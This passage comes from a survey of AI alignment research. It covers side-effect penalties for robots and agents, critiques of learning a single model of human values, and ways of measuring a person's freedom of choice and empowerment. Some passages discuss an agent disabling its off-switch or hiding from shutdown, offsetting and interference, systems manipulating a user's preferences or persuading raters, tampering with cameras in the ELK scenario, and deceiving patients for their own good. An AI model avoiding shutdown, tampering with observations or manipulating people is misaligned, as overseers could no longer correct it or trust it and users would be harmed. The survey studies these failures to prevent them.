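The simplest baseline is the robot's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer eats it, every state containing that sushi becomes unreachable, and the robot incurs the penalty. To avoid this, the robot takes the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. It is a serious flaw in a method meant to keep options open, because the robot preserves an option by stopping a person from using it.

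The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. In the experiments, many versions of the penalty led to *offsetting*, in which the robot rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

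The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for just that step, so the robot is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. This misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, with the robot idle afterward in both cases, and compare the two futures. Doing nothing can still be a terrible default. A robot driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

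In these tests, agents using relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided interference and offsetting. They also pushed a box along a recoverable route instead of into a corner, a test that agents using the plain reversibility penalty failed with every baseline. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose λ by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The tests show that a good λ existed in these worlds, but not that a designer would find it without the hidden measure.

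### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type *i* that the robot can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is doing nothing, the robot maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

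Suppose a robot has two auxiliary reward functions, each with a value of 10 if it does nothing. Knocking over a vase lowers the first to 4 and doesn't change the second. The total change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.2, so the robot walks around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than that.

Turner and colleagues argue that random rewards can protect things a person cares about because the abilities to achieve different goals are related. Broken equipment, for example, gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer meant. Five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their small test worlds, which would be surprising if the values of different goals were unrelated.

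The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. If a person would switch the robot off when it does nothing, hiding from that person increases what the robot can do, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two penalties with their inaction baseline, but pointed out that penalising gains can also discourage the robot from making useful changes.

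Turner and colleagues used five small tests of whether a robot would trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five when given a perfect model of the world. A version that learned without a model disabled the switch. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline did too, and it also put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass as well if it adopts their baseline and penalises gains. If they are right, the better score comes mostly from those two choices and is weak evidence that random rewards work better than reachable states.

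The penalty can also stop the robot from doing its job. In most of these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the robot unable to earn any auxiliary reward. The fraction was then 1 and the robot's total reward was 1 − λ, so for any λ above 1 it never reached the goal.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living patterns grow and die. They used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and measured damage to green patterns that the task reward did not cover. On the easiest building task, their agent caused 28% as much damage as an agent trained without a penalty. On a task with randomly spreading cells, it caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker on two other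 tasks. The agent caused three-quarters as much damage on a pruning task, and on a building task with more green cells it caused 63% as much and earned less reward. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

These results were an advance over earlier work on small grids, but the main comparison tested agents in the environments where they had trained. On the static tasks with more green cells or with pruning, a crude penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more damage, though it also reduced reward more.

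### Possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason for caring about lost options in the first place: people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across the room cannot later put flowers in it. They add a bonus to the task reward:

bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^nᵢ

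F(i) is the probability of future task *i*, nᵢ is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it from *s*, and D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Without a baseline, this robot takes the sushi from the customer, because some future task might involve sushi.

To prevent that, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second robot that did nothing during the current task. The bonus for task *i* becomes γ raised to the larger of the two robots' distances from the goal. If the first robot is 3 steps away and the idle one is 5, the bonus is γ⁵, so being closer earns nothing extra. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the idle robot's world, that robot can never complete the sushi task, and the bonus for that task is 0 whatever the first robot does. Krakovna and colleagues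 prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

In the tests, the robot without a baseline took the sushi every time and the one with a baseline never did. Both avoided side effects in worlds with vases, boxes and coins, while a robot rewarded for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. A robot that used a neural network to approximate the bonus was less reliable, causing about one side effect per episode in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with three without the bonus. Here λ was set to the highest value that still let the robot do its task, which a designer could find without knowing the right answer.

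This work also reversed the earlier advice about baselines. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Comparing with inaction from the start gives it a reason to do so. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to distinguish desirable offsetting from undesirable offsetting. A designer who wants a vase rescued should reward every state in which it is whole, not just the act of lifting it off the belt.

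Chance events remain a problem. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, the robot should not interfere on those visits, but it should still avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. It would need to know what the visitor would have done on that particular visit. A simulator can replay the visit to find out, but a real robot cannot.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to robots that will be given a series of jobs. When asked to put one block on a red area, a planner that considered only that job moved an obstructing block onto the blue area, where it was in the way of the next job. A planner that also estimated the effort future jobs would take put the obstructing block where it would not be in the way, which took slightly more effort.

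### Penalties for language-model agents

Much of the recent work concerns language-model agents that use software tools. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing its auxiliary rewards with scores from separate overseers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a similar penalty above the agent's ordinary task, so task reward cannot outweigh it.

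According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly dealt with side effects in tool-using agents when evaluating them. ToolEmu, for example, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them. Other systems put a guard around the agent. Progent allows each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks calls that are hard to reverse. A guard that strictly blocks irreversible calls runs into the omelette problem, because users ask for some irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

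An agent can lose an option just by reading something. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in worlds where reading something may lock it, so the agent can no longer make a change it needs. In other recent tests of side effects, an unnecessary read wastes a call at worst.

### Whose options the penalty protects

Inverse reward design needs a proxy reward, the environment it was written for, a model of the designer's mistakes, and a set of reward functions that includes one that is roughly right. The penalties need a baseline, a weight, a way to predict what the robot could still do, and a list of states or goals. Treating all of those states or goals as equally important is itself a choice. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. That would bring back part of the model of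 values that the penalty was meant to avoid.

The two approaches also catch different mistakes. A penalty can protect the vase that Alice forgot in training, which inverse reward design can't do. But a penalty wouldn't stop a robot from vacuuming at three in the morning, because waking everyone doesn't close off any of the robot's own options. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning could prevent that if the robot never worked at night in training and represents the time of day.

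But neither approach measures what the *person* can do. Heitzig and Potham make this criticism of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which assess lost options from the agent's perspective. Turner and colleagues chose this perspective deliberately, because a robot that keeps its abilities can still do the right thing once the designer corrects its reward function. This safeguard is sensible for a designer who stays in charge of the robot, but much weaker for a person who cannot give it orders.

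Suppose the robot in the hallway locks door B and keeps the key. The person can now enter only one room instead of two. But the robot can unlock the door at any time, so every state remains reachable for the robot, and with γ at 1 the relative reachability penalty is zero. Attainable utility preservation penalises easily reversed actions only lightly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for bystanders, people whom an assistant affects but does not work for. An assistant can make a bystander's actions matter less while the states the bystander might want stay reachable through someone else's actions, and a measure of reachability then does not change.

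The penalties can also discourage the robot from helping. If the robot gives the person its only key, it can no longer lock or unlock the door itself. Both penalties may count that as a loss, even though the person can now enter the room without waiting for the robot.

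## Arguments against relying on one model of human values

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a side-effect penalty would work better if the designer could learn which states matter to people. Critics of value learning doubt that a system can learn this well enough to act on it. They argue that the same behaviour fits many different values, that AI systems can change people's preferences, that some values have no common scale, and that people should work out for themselves what they want. Some conclude that a system should not commit to any model of values, but someone could accept all four premises and still reject that conclusion.

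*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample came from papers citing four influential works on training models with human feedback, so it probably overstates how common this practice is in alignment research as a whole.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The paper assumes the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

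Suppose the person in the hallway always walks to room C. The natural explanation is that they want to be in C and plan sensibly, but three other kinds of explanation also fit this behaviour, and would fit any other. The person might want nothing and have a planner that produces this walk whatever the reward function. They might value each step for its own sake, with a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. Or they might hate every step and have a planner that always picks the most hated action.

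The opposite of the natural explanation fits equally well, because someone who wants to stay out of C but plans as badly as possible would take the same walk. In general, if (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. A robot that accepted this second explanation would lock door C to help the person. Watching the person in other buildings wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same steps there too.

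Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three odd explanations need only a few lines on top of the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Flipping the signs also adds only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish what the person wants from its opposite.

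A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give informal arguments that the realistic explanation is longer, and they label this a conjecture. For any programming language where a few basic operations take little code, they prove that the three odd explanations are among the shortest that fit, and that a mirror image is about as long as the explanation it reverses.

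One objection is that people routinely work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as sensible behaviour that don't come from observation alone. Designers can build such assumptions into a machine. Noisy rationality is one, but it is too crude because people's mistakes are systematic rather than random.

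Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a better assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. Under this assumption, the mirror image, in which people carefully defeat their own aims, becomes very unlikely, since nobody has a reason to spend scarce effort that way. This answers the practical worry well, but the theoretical point still holds, because resource rationality is itself an assumption about what makes behaviour sensible.

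### What language models change

Language models learn from text in which people often explain themselves and each other. A sentence such as "she meant to turn left but was looking at her phone" separates a person's aim from their mistake, which behaviour alone does not do. Writing is also behaviour, and perfectly consistent liars could have produced the same text, but assuming that most people mean what they write is far easier than measuring every human bias.

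The first premise therefore matters much less in practice for ordinary requests than it did in 2017. A 2026 assistant that reads "C, please" can easily dismiss the possibility that the person wants the opposite. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that language models might approximate the meaning of words such as "helpful" and "honest", but doubted that models could reason reliably with these concepts. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so there is now less reason for that doubt.

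People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if a language model has learned all these opinions, it must still use one of them to decide whether someone's third hour of scrolling is what they want or a mistake.

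A system that understands people may not act on that understanding. The models that Su and Cardie tested could often recognise ambiguous questions but seldom asked for clarification. A system that understands people well is also better able to change what they want.

### Preferences that a system can change

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more, and if it stops, he goes back to his old self. Sceptical Bob gives 10 to each step without conspiracy theories and −100 to each step with them, even for times when he would be a believer. Believing Bob gives −100 to each step without them and 100 to each step with them. Over three steps, the totals are:

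| Whose scores count | System never shows them | System always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the system loses 100 on the first step, while Bob is still a sceptic, and gains 100 on each of the next two. A system that maximises this total converts him. With only two steps, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20, so the system would leave him alone. But planning less far ahead does not always help. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that ignores the future is the most likely to use it.

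Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the bottom row, because people click on what they want at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to letting Bob's final self score everything. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score higher by persuading them. Under that rule, the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step.

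Using Bob's initial preferences throughout protects him only because he happens to start as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and if he drifted away, it would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on fresh feedback might not end it, since Bob would ask for more of the same.

A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can even change what that person wants. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that maximises his initial preferences gets him to take up poetry and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

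Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing meets this condition. Like the inaction baselines used in side-effect penalties, the rule also has the weakness of treating whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable.

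Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would side with sceptical Bob, who wants the system to leave him alone, and with energised Diana, who wants it to step in. No rule based only on the numbers can side with both. A fuller description of the two cases might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could include everything that matters.

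Someone might object that many apparent changes in preference are not changes in values. A person who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten still likes breakfast. A single reward function could cover the person both before and after eating by taking their state of mind as an input. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle whose scores count. If the system scores each step by the person's state of mind at the time, this is again the case in the bottom row of the table.

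A better version of the objection is that the system should aim at what the person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It probably works for Bob if his new tastes depend on false beliefs. It works less well for someone who adopts a new way of life, or who practises an art until they come to love it, because neither their earlier nor their later self has to be wrong about anything. Such cases are much rarer than changes of mood or belief, so this premise is strongest for systems that a person uses for years.

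A system that maximises Bob's options gains nothing from pleasing him, so it has no incentive to convert him for that purpose. But it may have no reason to avoid converting him either, because the number of things he could do stays the same. As a believer, he can still open the same doors and read the same pages.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 a month in one country should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this gap in preferences, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one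 is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

Defenders of utility functions argue that a trader could exploit anyone with these gaps in their preferences. Suppose the person swaps staying for moving, because neither is better. They then swap moving for staying with $100 less a month, again because neither is better. They are now worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can protect themselves by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up staying, they would refuse to stay with $100 less a month. This seems to answer the objection that such gaps are irrational.

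A harder objection is that people do eventually choose, and someone could infer from a person's decision about whether to emigrate how much they value freedom relative to security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something like this in narrow settings. People shopping for groceries are usually willing to trade price against quality, and a learned reward function can serve them well. In more difficult decisions, such as choosing a career or a country, the act of choosing may create a ranking that did not exist before. A system that had already ranked the options on one scale could steer people towards one of them before they had formed a preference of their own.

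One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines those judgements as far as they can, and then decides. An assistant with such a model could recognise that freedom and security favour different options and that the person has no settled way to combine them. It could then leave the choice to the person.

This premise is a reason not to put everything on one scale, but a model with separate scores for freedom and security is still a model of values. A measure of choice also produces a single number. An assistant that applied it to the would-be emigrant would rank the two countries by how much each allows the person to do, and so would answer the question Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to leave open.

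### Leaving the deliberation to people

The fourth premise applies even if it is easy to learn what people want. If a system could predict the conclusion someone would reach after years of thought, acting on that prediction now would still replace the person's reasoning with the predicted conclusion.

A version of this argument comes from discussion of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that people see a happy scene whatever is really happening. The system may have information about the tampering that the people watching lack, and the research aims to extract it.

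In the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, one participant says ARC hopes to train AI systems to take actions that people like, using the elicited knowledge to help people judge the consequences. Another participant worries that this would satisfy, and perhaps lock in, desires that people would rather not have, such as the desire to hurt others to get ahead.

In a further reply, a writer from ARC's side hopes that AI will give people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" while preserving option value. The writer adds that people should decide when and how AI enters their deliberation, without being forced by competitive pressure to deploy a system. Every proposal the writer had seen for replacing moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad.

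The thread also quotes the ARC report's scheme for judging a future that nobody yet understands. A person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and chooses whom to trust with later judgements, by default their own near-future self. Each delegate chooses the next, and over many steps the delegates should become wise enough to evaluate the far future.

This works only if each handover goes well. If a system turned Bob into a believer overnight, tomorrow's Bob would be a poor delegate, and he would choose another believer to succeed him. The elicited knowledge is supposed to let Bob foresee this and choose someone else. But a system that protects people's deliberation must still distinguish influences that help them think from those that interfere. A good teacher and a skilled manipulator both change people's minds, and Carroll and colleagues found no general rule for telling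 such cases apart.

More time also doesn't guarantee good conclusions, since someone who wants to hurt others may still want to after careful thought. The argument from deliberation is still a good reason to avoid irreversible decisions, because a mistaken conclusion does less harm if people can revise it. But it isn't a reason to stop eliciting people's preferences, since ARC's plan preserves options only if informed people approve of actions that do so.

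### Other responses to the same problems

A value learner can respond to the first premise by considering many possible reward functions, but this works only if it has already made some normative assumptions. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to R and its negative, −R. The expected reward of any action is then 0.5R − 0.5R = 0, so the robot has no reason to open any door. Once it assumes that people are roughly sensible, it can rule out −R, and its uncertainty about the two rooms is a reason to open both. A robot that counts options opens both without this calculation. But opening doors helps only if people use their options to get what they want, which is also an assumption about how people plan.

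Uncertainty also doesn't capture incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing values. A system that gives a 60% chance to freedom being worth more to a person than security treats the answer as a fact it hasn't yet discovered. If the person has no settled answer, further questions can't reveal one, and a system that keeps asking may create one.

Continual updating helps when a person changes their mind independently, but it doesn't help Bob, because the system learns his current preferences, including any it persuaded him to adopt.

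Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They point out that existing training already does this in part, since raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally want it. A standard against manipulation could forbid converting Bob even if he would later be grateful. Someone still has to define manipulation, but people can dispute a written standard in a way they can't dispute a learned reward function.

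In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) doubt that negotiation is enough. People who tolerate bribery or deception may endorse both, even through a fair procedure. Kazeev and Phan want AI to follow what people aspire to on reflection instead of what they reward in the moment. For instance, people say they want accurate and honest answers but tend to reward agreement. On this view, an AI system should pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a testimonial.

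Kazeev and Phan would judge competence by results, such as whether a user's business survives, rather than by the user's satisfaction. They recognise that a system judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by giving patients inflated confidence in a medicine, which makes them more likely to keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a limit that good results can't override.

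Their evidence that momentary approval is a poor guide is better than their evidence that people everywhere would share these aspirations after reflection. Their proposal also favors the reflective self over the one who clicks, and the cases of Bob and Diana show why it is difficult to choose between selves. The limits also leave many decisions open. A robot in the hallway that is accurate, honest and lawful still has to find out which room the person wants, or open both doors.

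*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects mainly that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. A recommender system turns a user's wish for meaningful connection into a measure of engagement, the company turns that into a count of daily users, and the market turns that into quarterly revenue. The paper responds with richer models of value. Jobst Heitzig, who developed the human power measure with Potham, is a co-author, so supporting such models need not mean opposing measures of choice.

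Edelman and colleagues also criticise writing values down as plain text and relying on a language model to interpret them. Text places no limits on what counts as a value, so a political slogan can pass for one. They propose "thick" models instead, which represent why people care about something and how their values support one another. If a user asks for help with their health, an assistant with such a model might find out that they mean vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

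A thick model could capture more about why a person wants something than a preference ranking can, and so help a system apply that person's values in new situations. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Its designers also have to decide in advance what can count as a value, which is a stronger commitment than a preference model requires. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, out of either ambition or social pressure. A thick model can distinguish these motives, which a preference model can't, but the system still has to infer from what the person says and does which explanation is true.

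## Measuring how much choice a person has

A robot that protects a person's choices, instead of modelling their values, needs a way to tell which of two sets of options offers more choice. The simplest method is to count the options. Economists studied it because they wanted to judge people's circumstances by how free they are, as well as by how much they like what they end up with.

### Counting options

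*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms. A ≻ B means that set A offers more freedom than set B, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

- **No choice:** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Extra option:** {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
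- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, so that A ~ B and B ~ C imply A ~ C, only one ranking satisfies all three axioms. In that ranking, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size tie.

A house with a library, a kitchen, a study and a garden shows why. By the no-choice axiom, {library} ~ {study}, and adding the kitchen to both gives {library, kitchen} ~ {study, kitchen}. Likewise, {kitchen} ~ {garden}, and adding the study to both gives {study, kitchen} ~ {study, garden}. So {library, kitchen} ~ {study, garden}, although the two sets have nothing in common. Similar steps show that all sets of the same size tie. For sets of different sizes, adding the study to both sides of {library, kitchen} ≻ {library} gives {library, kitchen, study} ≻ {library,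 study}. Since sets of equal size tie, any three options rank above any two.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" and take the theorem as a reason to give up or weaken at least one axiom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that the no-choice axiom is mainly responsible for the result, because rankings still depend only on the number of options when the other two axioms are weakened. If an extra option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only additional ranking allowed is the trivial one, in which all sets tie. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, the possible rankings include those that count options up to some limit, such as three, and ignore the rest.

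### Bad options

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom, under which all situations with only one option offer equal freedom. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) quotes his example, in which he wants to walk home from the office. Sen finds it absurd to say that he is equally free whether he may only walk or may only hop on one leg. Counting options gives an even stranger result, ranking permission to hop or crawl above permission to walk. Sen concludes that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences".

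One reply is that the hopper has as much freedom as the walker, but the hopper's freedom is worth less. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (Van Hees, 2004) makes this distinction and argues that only the value of freedom depends on preferences. This may be right about the concept of freedom, but it doesn't help someone designing a robot. If the robot can preserve either a person's option to walk or their options to hop and crawl, the designer presumably wants it to preserve the option to walk.

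Another reply is to give each option a weight and add up the weights instead of counting options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, suggests this for cases where one option provides good nutrition and basic liberties while another means starvation and severe restrictions. Weighted counts satisfy the extra-option and independence axioms, but someone has to choose the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert also proves that if two sets are ranked the same way under every choice of positive weights, one contains the other. A robot that doesn't weigh options can therefore rank B and C together above B alone, but it can't compare B with C, or walking with hopping and crawling.

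Jones and Sugden, who had proposed the no-choice axiom before Pattanaik and Xu, tried to use the preferences a reasonable person might have instead of those of the particular person. They call an option significant if some reasonable person in that position would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant, and {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant. The no-choice axiom gives {hop} ~ {walk}. Together these imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, so at least one of the principles must be rejected.

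Foster describes a ranking that drops the no-choice axiom and starts with a list of preferences the person might turn out to have, an approach related to David Kreps's work on people who are unsure of their future tastes. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. If the list has one preference, only the best option in each set matters. When the list includes every logically possible preference, the ranking can again compare two sets only if one contains the other. To get a useful ranking between these extremes, someone has to leave some preferences off the list, such as a preference for hopping home.

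### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves criticised the independence axiom with an example about transport. A traveller who can only take a train has as much choice as one who can only take a blue car, because neither has any choice. If both can also take a red car, independence requires the train and the red car to offer exactly as much choice as the two cars. Most people would say the two cars offer less. Counting the hallway's doors instead of its rooms causes the same problem.

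A natural fix is to group similar options and count the groups. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a version of this, but van Hees objects that it ignores how different the groups are from each other. A blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Klemisch-Ahlert instead measures the range of the options. If options are points in a space, a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region the existing ones span. Van Hees objects that, on a left–right scale of political opinions, people allowed to express only the two extremes would then have as much freedom of speech as people allowed to express every opinion.

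Van Hees tries to make fuller use of degrees of difference and finds that reasonable rules can contradict each other. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and a new holiday's distance from a set is the difference in length between it and the closest holiday in the set. The rules keep the no-choice axiom but replace independence with two conditions. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both gives more freedom to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set, it still offers more after the option is added to both.

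The sets {1} and {4} tie. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. Two weeks differs by one week from the closest holiday in each set, so adding it gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same holidays in the opposite order reverses this ranking. Two weeks is further from four than from one, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding three weeks gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Van Hees finds similar contradictions with several other ways of measuring distance, though he notes that approaches with different assumptions produce consistent rankings.

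### Empowerment

All these rankings assume that a person gets whatever they choose. In practice people choose actions, and chance or other people help determine the outcome. Empowerment measures how much the outcome depends on the person's actions.

The measure starts from *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. If p(aᴴ) is the probability that the person takes action aᴴ, P(s′ | aᴴ) the probability that state s′ follows, and P(s′) its overall probability, then

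I(aᴴ; s′) = Σ p(aᴴ) · P(s′ | aᴴ) · log₂ [P(s′ | aᴴ) / P(s′)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and states. The result is in bits. It is 0 if the person's actions make no difference to what happens, and 1 if they settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Engineers who want to know how much a noisy telephone line *could* carry look for the pattern of inputs that gives the highest value, which they call the *channel capacity*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. For a person in state *s*, it is

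E(s) = max over p(aᴴ) of I(aᴴ; s′ | s)

The input can also be a sequence of actions, in which case s′ is the state after the last one.

Suppose the person in the hallway has to enter a room, and doors B and C are open. The maximum comes from choosing each room half the time, and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening D, which leads to the same room as C, adds a third action but no new outcome, so empowerment is still 1 bit. If staying in the hallway also counted as an outcome, there would be three outcomes, and empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

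Now suppose that one time in ten, the person ends up in the wrong room. There are still two rooms to count, but empowerment falls to

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If the person ended up in the wrong room half the time, empowerment would be 0. If they *always* ended up in the wrong room, it would be 1 bit again, because they could reach either room by heading for the other. Only someone who had noticed the pattern could use it, but empowerment measures how much control a person's actions could give them, whether or not they know how to use it.

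The measure also trades the number of options against their reliability in a way that people might not. Four rooms, each of which the person reaches about 81% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three, give about 1 bit, the same as two rooms the person can always reach. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore be indifferent between the two. Someone who wants B would choose the two reliable rooms, while someone who wants the fourth room would choose the four. This supports Heitzig and Potham's objection to measuring empowerment as an amount of information.

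Empowerment doesn't count exact duplicates, such as doors C and D, as separate choices, but it can count near-duplicates. A blue car and a red car lead to different states if the state description includes the car's colour. Suppose rooms B and C each have 500 places to stand, and the robot treats every place as a separate state. The person has about 10 bits of empowerment, and locking one room removes only 1 bit. The robot could restore that bit by clearing enough furniture from the other room to double the number of places to stand. The designer still has to decide which differences matter, just as someone grouping cars and trains does.

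Sen's objection applies in full. Being able to hop or crawl home gives 1 bit, and being able only to walk gives 0.

### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment, the measure in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, uses the person's actual pattern of actions:

effective empowerment = 𝔼[Σₜ γᵗ · I(aᴴₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

where 𝔼 is the expected value, *t* counts time steps, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. With γ at 0.9, the average gap is about ten steps. The mutual information in each term depends on how the person and the robot actually behave. The sum over time gives the robot a reason to act now so that the person has more influence later.

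For a single choice of room, the sum has only one term. The two measures then compare as follows:

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
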